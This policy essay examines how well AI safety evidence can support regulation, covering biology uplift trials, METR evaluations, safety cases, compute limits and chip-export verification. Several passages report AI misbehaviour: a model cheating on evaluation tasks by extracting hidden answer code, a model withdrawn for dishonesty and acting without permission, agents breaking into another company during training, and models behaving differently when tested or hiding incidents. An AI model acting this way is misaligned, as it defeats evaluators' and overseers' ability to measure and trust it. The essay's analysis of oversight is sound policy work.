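California and the European code both leave developers to set their own danger thresholds. An auditor can already check whether a company kept the commitments in its framework, but has few accepted standards for answering the scientific question of whether those commitments were good enough.

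The companies have asked for stricter rules than these. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI wants mandatory national regulation that depends on a model's capabilities. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed compulsory tests by state agencies or licensed private testers, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants a power to block the training or use of a model if its capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. To use that power fairly, an official would have to measure both capabilities and safeguards.

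### A trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons are one of the main dangers these rules address. Frontier models beat experts on written questions about laboratory protocols, but a written test doesn't show whether a beginner could follow the advice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

In an eight-week study in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience could use an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the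 samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, it would have needed about 870 participants to have a 90 percent chance. Other results point to a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69 percent of them kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55 percent of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raised success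 on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

How a regulator should act on that range depends on who carries the burden of proof. If the rule restricts a model only once a trial shows that it helps novices, these models stay on the market, because the range includes the possibility of no effect. They would be kept off the market under a rule that allows a model only once a trial has ruled out a doubling, because the range includes that too. The second rule would also give a developer good reason to pay for the larger trial, whereas under the first a developer benefits from a small, inconclusive one.

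The other difficulty is that trials are slow compared with model releases. GPT-5 came out with about two weeks of the trial left, and the results appeared six months after the last session, when companies were already selling newer models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their numbers as a worst case. They recommend that policymakers keep updating policy as new trial results come in, which would require people and laboratories that can run trials continuously.

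### One model, three readings

Software tests are much quicker, but their results can depend on a choice that has little to do with the model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

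The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such attempts, and the three obvious ways gave very different results. The last column shows how a legal limit at a time horizon of 24 hours would have worked, though no law sets one.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Over a 24-hour limit? |
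|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Treating each interval as roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives about a 12 percent chance that the true figure exceeds 24 hours under the usual method, and about a 90 percent chance if METR discards the cheating attempts. A company and a regulator could go to court over which method to use, and each would have a reasonable argument.

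If the usual method became law, it would also create a bad incentive. It counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats on the hardest tasks scores lower than one that solves them honestly, and cheating could keep a dangerous model under the limit. Counting cheating as success overstates how well the model writes software, although regulators should also worry about a model that can break into the test's hidden files. A legislator could avoid part of the problem by applying the limit to the top of the interval instead of the middle. Every version of this measurement would then have exceeded 24 hours, and OpenAI would have had reason to want more precise tests.

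METR considered none of the three numbers robust. A month earlier, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it had called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion was probably sensible, but it relied on the kind of expert judgement that a numerical limit is supposed to make unnecessary.

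METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI did not use that right to change any conclusion, but METR still advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on. A law that guaranteed evaluators access and the freedom to publish would remove that limitation, whereas better science would not.

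Mistakes in the questions are another source of error. OpenAI found that SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of coding ability, had flawed test cases and that its problems had leaked into training data. It audited 138 problems that models often failed, about 28 percent of the set, and at least 59 percent of these had test cases that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*). That is about one in six problems across the whole benchmark. The flawed cases lowered models' scores while the leaks raised them, so nobody could simply adjust the scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, released a new version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*).

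Both corrections came from people who had built or relied on the tests, and both took expert labour that no statute had provided for. A law that named either benchmark and a passing score would have made the errors part of the legal standard. The European wording, which refers to the state of the art, avoids this as long as some institution maintains the tests. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which makes the results even less reliable.

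Comparisons between models seem more reliable than absolute scores. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor in internal tests. It was less honest about its own actions and more likely to act without permission, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If both models take the same flawed test, many of the flaws affect both scores alike. A rule that a new model must be at least as honest as the last one would therefore be easier to apply than a rule requiring an absolute level of honesty, though it would be little use if the last model was already bad.

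### Safety cases

No single score can support a decision of this size, so some developers now want a written argument that draws on many kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour).

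This differs from most of the legal duties in its timing. A test before release can't prevent harm that a model causes during training, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

A Chinese news account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the details. The case covers the training itself, the barriers that contain the model and the monitoring of what it does. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. OpenAI also wants auditors to have enough access to check the argument.

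The value of a veto depends on the evidence available to whoever holds it. Suppose three leaders can each veto a run, and each has a 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one of them will spot it, but if they all rely on the same faulty evaluation, the chance stays close to 50 percent and adding a fourth leader does not raise it. All of them also work for the company that wants the run to continue. A regulator with the same veto would have fewer commercial reasons to approve, but without technical staff it would have to trust the same evaluation.

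Safety cases create demand for more kinds of research than tests alone do. A developer can argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, that barriers around the model would stop it, or that the model would not attempt serious harm even if it could. Evaluations support the first argument, which gets weaker as models improve. The second needs security research and monitoring. Only the third depends mainly on alignment and interpretability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a company that relies mostly on the second argument during training, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment, and gives alignment more weight as a model gains wider access. If capabilities keep growing, a government that requires safety cases will therefore also create demand for alignment research, even if the law doesn't mention it.

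By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. It acknowledged that this slows its releases, a delay its competitors may not face. OpenAI also concedes that safety cases for AI can't yet match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. thezvi doubts that the proposal would be sufficient, but thinks that implementing it fully would put the industry far ahead of where it is now.

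A shared rule must specify when a new safety case is due. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

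Perplexity is attractive because it changes smoothly as models improve and needs no judgement about what counts as cheating. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Using perplexity as a legal trigger would require a common body of text that no company had trained on and a tester with access to every model. Providing both would be work for the evaluators and verification researchers listed above.

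### Whether to wait for better evidence

If the tests are this uncertain, governments could wait for them to improve or act on the results they have. In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should follow scientific evidence and that governments should help produce it. They favour incentives for testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring of harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

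In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry about how people use the phrase "evidence-based policy". For decades, tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more evidence to postpone regulation. A high standard of proof also leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Casper and his coauthors conclude that regulation should first aim to uncover evidence, and they propose fifteen regulatory goals for doing this.

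The two camps recommend much the same first steps. They disagree about how a government should handle a plausible but unproven risk in the meantime. Researchers could put 153 novices in a laboratory, but they can't run a trial in which developers lose control of a superintelligent system. If a rule requires trial-quality evidence for every danger, governments will make careful policy on the risks of novices doing biology but won't address loss of control.

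The right standard of proof depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If a needless precaution causes a loss of c and a missed danger causes a loss of L, a government should act once the probability of danger exceeds c/(c + L). If L is 20 times c, that probability is about 5 percent. Scientists usually require much stronger evidence before they report an effect, which is reasonable for a journal but far too strict for a government facing a possible catastrophe. The same formula also protects developers when a precaution would do more harm than the danger. If L is only a quarter of c, a government should wait until the probability exceeds 80 percent.

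This also shows when another study is worth funding. Suppose officials put the probability of danger at 40 percent and would act at 5 percent or higher. A study that could lower their estimate only as far as 20 percent would not change their decision, however well it was run. If their estimate were 7 percent, a much smaller study could change it. A researcher who wants to influence policy should therefore look for questions on which officials are close to their threshold for acting, which may not be the most scientifically interesting ones.

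On balance, Casper and his co-authors make the stronger argument about timing. The biology trial was the largest of its kind, but it was partly out of date when it was published. A government that waited for it, and then for a bigger one, would always be deciding about models that companies had already replaced. But their argument is strongest for duties to disclose, test and report, which cost relatively little and produce evidence. It gives less support to a long halt, where c is enormous and a mistake is hard to notice afterwards.

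### Rules that seem to need less science

A sceptic could answer that governments regulate many things without understanding them well. Courts can award damages after an accident, laws can require companies to report incidents, and officials can count the operations used in training. None of this requires solving alignment or measuring a time horizon, so perhaps policy needs safety research less than researchers think.

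Liability is the sceptic's best case, because nobody has to predict the harm. Under a negligence rule, however, the court must decide what a careful developer would have done, which depends on which safety methods existed and how well they worked. Strict liability avoids that question by making a company pay whether or not it was careless. But the victim must still show that the model contributed to the harm, which may require records that only the developer has.

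Liability is a weaker deterrent against large disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is at most $10 billion. Liability would then give it at most a tenth of the incentive it should have, and none if the courts didn't survive the disaster. Amodei's proposal keeps liability in addition to the new rules, and companies that complied would still be liable, according to InfoCom. For ordinary harms, liability should also raise the value of alignment research, since a company that pays for accidents is more likely to adopt a method that prevents them.

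Incident reporting can reveal what tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A government that received such reports from every company could learn faster than any single company.

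A company can report only the incidents it detects. If 100 occur in a year and it detects 80, the regulator receives 80 reports. If 100 occur again the next year but the company detects only 40 because its models have become better at hiding them, reports fall by half and the regulator may think safety has improved. METR has the same worry about its own work. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might become more concerned if future models seemed to misbehave much less. Research on monitoring would let a regulator tell real improvement from concealment.

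A compute threshold is the only one of the three that can stop a dangerous model before it exists, and a government could adopt one now. But it is hard to enforce against a developer who wants to hide. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues found no method for verifying whether somebody was training a large model. They point out that a customer could split a run among several accounts, cloud companies or data centres, or disguise it with misleading activity. An honest company that reports its own totals raises no such difficulty, so the threshold works best on the developers regulators worry about least.

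A computing limit also goes out of date. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would fall below a limit of 10^25 in a little over two years. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware would bring more harmless models above the limit. To adjust the limit sensibly, officials need to know how much computing each capability now takes, which they can learn only by evaluating models.

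The sceptic's argument is strongest for a government that sets the limit very low and is willing to stop many harmless projects. Such a government could do without precise measurements for a while. The burden would grow as more universities and ordinary companies reached the limit and asked for exemptions, and officials would need evaluations to decide which exemptions to grant.

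## The engineering behind export controls and verified agreements

Officials can enforce a limit on computing only if they can find the computers. The United States has been trying to control where the most powerful AI chips go by restricting their export to China. These restrictions take effect long before a dangerous model exists, whereas controls on access to models apply only once a model is finished.

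The safety argument for chip controls is that Chinese developers with fewer chips fall further behind, which gives American developers more lead time to test and align their models without fear that a Chinese rival will overtake them. Good enforcement can produce that lead time, but export rules don't require anyone to use it for safety.

### What a chip advantage is worth in months

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's total computing power at about ten times China's, and equates that with a lead of one to two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a ratio of five to one, with the United States holding about 75 percent of the performance in its dataset and China 15 percent. It also found that the computing used to train the most notable models had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, tenfold growth takes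 about 20 months, which is within the one-to-two-year estimate.

If each factor of ten is worth 18 months, an F-fold advantage is worth 18 × log₁₀(F) months. Astral Codex Ten reports the Institute for Progress's projections of how much computing power each country would add in 2026 under different chip policies.

| Chip policy | US additions relative to China's | Lead at 18 months per factor of ten | Lead at 6 months per factor of ten |
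|---|---|---|---|
| Controls hold, with no smuggling | 31 times | 27 months | 9 months |
| Smuggling continues at its usual rate | 10 times | 18 months | 6 months |
| The US also allows direct sales of advanced chips | About 2 times | 5 months | 2 months |

The ratios describe new chips, so the leads would appear only if the same policy lasted for several years. The last column assumes that a tenfold advantage yields a lead of only six months. The gap between models may be smaller than the gap in chips suggests, because methods spread between the two countries, sometimes through theft, and several American companies share the American total. Under this assumption, stopping the smuggling adds about three months to the lead instead of nine.

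Suppose that American companies are 24 months from a dangerous capability. On the more generous conversion, China reaches it in month 42 if smuggling continues and in month 51 if it stops. If the American companies keep racing, they get there in month 24 either way, so stopping smuggling gives safety researchers no extra time. If smuggling stops and the companies delay reaching it until month 33, researchers have 37 percent more time, and China is still 18 months behind.

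No single company can easily make that choice. If its closest American competitor is two months behind, a company that waits nine months loses its lead after two, however few chips China has. The government would need a rule that binds all American developers, such as the common rule in Gan's model. Export controls don't replace such a rule, but they make it easier to adopt because the United States gives away less to China by following it.

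The safety rules American states have passed so far barely reduce the country's lead over China. Astral Codex Ten guesses that these rules and the next round of proposals might together add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training, which would cut a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth 18 months, the loss is about five days. People who oppose safety rules because of China therefore have far more reason to worry about chips.

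### Whether controls backfire

Critics of the controls argue that scarcity will eventually force Chinese researchers to do more with less. Astral Codex Ten replies that researchers in both countries already look for efficiency as hard as they can, and that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones when the chips are counted properly. I find the second point stronger, because a shortage can change what people work on even if it can't make them work harder. Still, an efficient method that spreads to American companies multiplies their effective computing power too. It would leave the ratio between the two countries' computing power roughly unchanged but bring dangerous capabilities closer for everyone, a harm to safety that people miss if they consider only the race.

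Astral Codex Ten considers the argument that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on American suppliers historically naive, since China has long wanted its own chip industry and can buy American chips while it builds one. According to the blog, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. If so, export controls would give only a temporary lead, and a government that wanted to use it for safety would have to do so before about the mid-2030s.

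The worry that export controls intensify the race is harder to dismiss. Leaky controls could leave China only slightly behind, and in the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile rival in that position cuts corners on safety. Controls also signal hostility, which might make Chinese leaders less willing to sign an agreement. But as Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A points out, a country that expects to lose a race has a reason to accept an enforced tie. Nobody has good evidence about which reaction would be stronger.

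### How enforcement has gone

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone had diverted AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and attributed the diversion to "our customers' customers' customer".

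Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) reports that the company recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware subject to the controls. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and carried out an on-site check with Singapore's police in June 2025, after which the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to a joint statement by the two departments cited in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The main claims vary widely in how well established they are.

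| Claim | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips to China | Huang concedes it; US prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations |
| Megaspeed sent chips to China | The Justice Department is investigating but has announced no charges; Nvidia says it has found no proof |
| Nvidia knowingly broke the export rules | Huang denies it; prosecutors treat Nvidia as a witness |
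| Goods reached Megaspeed after Nvidia blocked sales to it | The New York Times found over $800 million worth in shipping records |

The New York Times investigation, republished in The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, also found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. Senators questioned Huang about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. According to *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Huang denies giving her confidential information, and the attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not decided whether she was a Chinese spy.

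Until recently, Chinese companies could also use controlled chips without smuggling them, by remotely accessing overseas data centres that earlier rules did not fully cover, The Standard reports. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites such use in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Even perfect tracking of chip locations would not have revealed who was using the chips.

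The Institute for Progress's figures imply that smuggled chips would make up roughly two-thirds of China's new computing power in 2026 (smuggling lowers the ratio from 31 to 10, so China adds about three times as much). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for stopping the smuggling, has about $50 million a year to spend on chip controls, according to Astral Codex Ten. Enforcement therefore falls short partly because it lacks money and staff, which no new invention would fix. Two bipartisan bills, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, would add controls.

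### Locating chips

A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a signed challenge from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. The answer doesn't prove the chip's location if a smuggler can copy its secret key and answer from somewhere else. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip, but officials would know from the missing answers which buyer to visit.

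Nvidia long resisted such ideas. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and tracking functions in hardware would give attackers a target, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*. He compared them to the Clipper chip, a failed American plan of the 1990s to build government access into encrypted communications. By December 2026 Huang was telling senators that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to detect smuggling. That is the company's own claim, and it matters whether a chip's owner can switch the tracking off. Reber had accepted optional software under the user's control, which a smuggler would disable.

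An agreement between governments could rely more on paperwork. Under Plan A, the two countries would start from the sales records of chip designers and factories, and Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that this would trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites the plan's main text, which gives a slightly different figure and says each side would be confident within a year that the other was hiding no more than about 1 percent. Companies that had bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) would declare them first. The threshold would then drop to about 2,800, or 0.001 percent of the world's total. Satellite images would reveal half of the roughly 1 percent that sales records can't trace, and both governments would offer money and amnesty for the rest.

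If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001 percent of the total, the world in the scenario has about 280 million, and the hidden 1.5 percent is 4.2 million. Megaspeed's $13.3 billion in contracts would buy about 1.3 million at the scenario's price of $10,000 each, nearly a third of the hidden share. Nobody has established how many of its chips went to China, if any. But one middleman of that size could make the estimate wrong, and American investigators have been looking into this one since 2024. A treaty would give investigators Chinese inspections and more help from third countries, so they would probably do better than they do now. I would treat 98.5 percent as a goal, because the enforcement record does not yet support it as an estimate.

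Ordinary computers are a smaller problem. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread over separate locations reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used advanced AI chips. Plan A estimates that it would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and personal computers to train a single frontier model.

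### Telling training from other uses

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. An agreement might allow companies to run existing models for customers (inference) but ban training new ones, and the same chips can do both.

The leading proposal records the data that passes between servers and checks a small sample of it later. It works like this:

1. A device called a network tap copies the traffic on a cable.
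2. The tap computes a hash of each record, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. The inspector gets the signed hashes and the operator keeps the records.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching records.
4. Separate computers repeat the work from the recorded inputs, using an approved model, and check that they get the recorded outputs.

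Traffic from a secret training run would not match what the approved model produces. Inspectors can check a small sample because training takes so many steps. If they check one computation in a thousand, an operator who hides 100 forbidden computations has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding detection, but one who hides 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance.

*Fides*, an open-source software version, shows the same effect in a simulation. An operator who slips one training step into each reporting period has about a 46 percent chance of being caught in any one period, and an over 99 percent chance of being caught within ten. But the simulation uses invented traffic, and its developers say the part that separates training from inference is too simple to withstand a determined opponent.

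Tests on real hardware have begun. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering company Amodo Design says it is building a pilot with taps and recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed with H100 servers at a government-funded research institute. The institute's attackers decide how to test the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and they have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. That promise is valuable because both companies would benefit from demand for their products.

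Scaling network taps from a single rack to a data centre leaves basic questions open. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists several, such as whether the light in an optical cable needs amplifying after a tap splits it, and whether factories could make enough taps in time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an Oxford study of recording all of a cluster's traffic, doesn't cover undeclared chips or address which uses an agreement should allow. A tap can show what a known cluster did, but someone has to find the cluster by other means first.

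A cruder approach is to limit the bandwidth between racks, which slows training instead of detecting it. Training across many racks normally requires them to exchange large updates, whereas answering a customer takes little data. At one byte per parameter, an update for a trillion-parameter model is a terabyte, which takes about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a second. Developers could respond with training methods that exchange updates less often. Even the largest training run across scattered sites has been small, which suggests that this is still hard, though few people have had a strong reason to try it at frontier scale.

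Inspectors could also have the operator erase each machine's memory at intervals, so that a secret run loses its progress. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates from early tests that erasing a machine built on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take about 24 hours, because disks are slow to overwrite, or about 43 minutes excluding the disks. A daily wipe would therefore take either the whole day or about 3 percent of it. Designers might keep the disks outside the machines that need wiping, but they would then have to control what the machines can load from them.

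### Hardware that reveals tampering

Inspectors can't watch every cable, and an operator who can open a network tap or a chip can falsify what it reports. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes putting a second processor next to the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. This "guarantee processor" would check that the chip follows agreed rules, for example by counting the operations a group of chips performs. Engineers could build it into new chips or add it to existing ones.

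Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that verification hardware could make it safer to export chips widely, because sellers could still enforce conditions on how buyers use them. A developer could also prove that its model had passed certain safety evaluations without revealing the model. If this worked, governments could replace some export bans with conditions, and the research would do much more for safety than help catch smugglers.

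It remains a proposal, and the strongest reasons for doubt come from people who want verification to succeed. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, Cankaya expects that nobody will soon be able to guarantee tamper-proof hardware against a capable state, if anyone ever can. Neither side would trust advanced chips made by the other, and new AI hardware takes years to reach data centres. His design needs no new chips. It adds taps, made largely from existing parts, to existing data centres and protects them with guards, cameras and random inspections.

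Technology for guarding data centres is more mature than technology for protecting chips. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities that could protect model weights against the most advanced state attackers, and RAND thinks they could be built today with proven technology. They use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Because these facilities have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergencies and pilot projects. Plan A would need this kind of security anyway, since it keeps possibly hostile AIs in guarded data centres.

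### Inspections that don't leak secrets

A government might accept the taps but refuse the inspectors, because the records contain customers' conversations, military work and the methods that give a company its advantage. Hamamoto summarises the version of *AI 2040* where a deal fails, in which the United States turns China down because it won't allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

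Cankaya tries to avoid that choice. The operator brings the selected records to an isolated room inside the facility, where computers check them and release only an answer in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, such as "inference on an approved model". Each side uses its own simple chips for the steps it has to trust, and the two sides compare results. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could eventually replace the room, but Cankaya doesn't consider them ready.

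A verification system can deter cheating without catching every violation. A state that wants to cheat while staying in the agreement has to avoid detection every time, so cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. If that loss would be five times the gain, a 20 percent chance of detection is enough to cancel the gain.

False alarms may threaten an agreement more than missed violations do. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of computations a day. At five million checks a day and one harmless error per million, inspectors would have five mismatches to explain daily. If they dismiss the mismatches, a real violation can go unnoticed, but if they treat each one as a breach, the agreement would collapse within weeks. Engineers can measure the usual error rates in advance, but diplomats have to agree on how to respond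 to an alarm. I have seen no sign that anyone has tested a response procedure between rival governments.

### How Plan A's timetable holds up

According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author has recommended grants to organisations that build the technology, it would take one to two years to get ready. Cankaya is more ambitious and wants a system that operators can install within weeks or months of a decision, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost $200 billion, so the limits for that machine would be $20 billion and $2 billion. He based these goals on what he thinks governments and companies would accept, and nobody has built a system that shows whether engineers can meet them.

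The state of the work suggests that one to two years is optimistic. *Fides* reports that Amodo Design graded four of the 17 engineering tasks Plan A's approach requires as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. (These add up to 18, so at least one figure is wrong.) Much of this work could go faster with more money, and some tasks don't depend on one another. But installation across many data centres and attacks on the finished system by people who want to break it both come after the pilots.

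In its first year, Plan A relies on declarations, inspectors and a pause in all new training while engineers fit the monitoring devices. A total pause is much easier to check than a rule that allows some training and forbids the rest, so a deal signed next year could probably start this way. Engineers would need longer to distinguish permitted from forbidden training without exposing secrets. If they missed the deadline, governments would have to either accept a stricter pause than they wanted or allow some training without being able to verify compliance.

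Harack (2025) concludes in *Verification for International AI Governance* that workable approaches to verification exist, and that early investment can make later agreements more feasible by lowering costs and security concerns. That seems right to me, because leaders negotiate over what they think they can check. An engineer who shortens the preparation from two years to one may therefore change which agreements leaders will consider.

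### Where the extra demand goes

Chip controls raise the value of hardware security and verification research fairly directly. Location checks would be useful in 2027 even if the US and China never signed an agreement, because they help against smuggling. Recomputation depends more on an agreement, although a domestic regulator could use it to confirm that a company runs only approved models. Someone would have to decide which models to approve, so this also creates work for people who build evaluations. Cankaya says the field is short of people and lacks a shared plan, and in his study of network taps he asks in particular for people with backgrounds in networking, hardware or security. An alignment researcher would need retraining to fill most of these jobs.

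The benefit to alignment research depends on how companies use the lead time. If better enforcement adds nine months and there is a 20 percent chance that the government makes companies use them for safety, alignment researchers gain 1.8 months on average. On the less generous conversion, they gain about two and a half weeks. A verified agreement writes the delay into its terms, so neither country has to trust its own companies to hold back voluntarily. An engineer who makes such an agreement possible may give alignment researchers more time than one who eliminates the remaining smuggling.

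## How the United States government has controlled model releases

American officials intervened in the release of frontier models several times in 2026. The researcher with two job offers would want to know what technical evidence the officials had, who produced it, and whether better evidence would have changed their decisions, because her tests are of little use to a government that would make the same decisions without them.

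### The order against Fable 5

Until June 2026, the US government had applied AI export controls mainly to chips. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied them to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that week. It was a limited version of the more advanced Mythos 5, which the company had restricted to a small group of users because it feared cyberattacks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026).

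Accounts of the order conflict. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the administration revoked public access to Fable, but the order itself was narrower. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the order suspended access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order required US approval before foreign nationals could use the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

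According to Anthropic's dates, reported in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access on 1 July. Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had a quick, reliable way to check users' nationality, but presumably it had none.

The technical evidence concerned a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down because the order restricted it.

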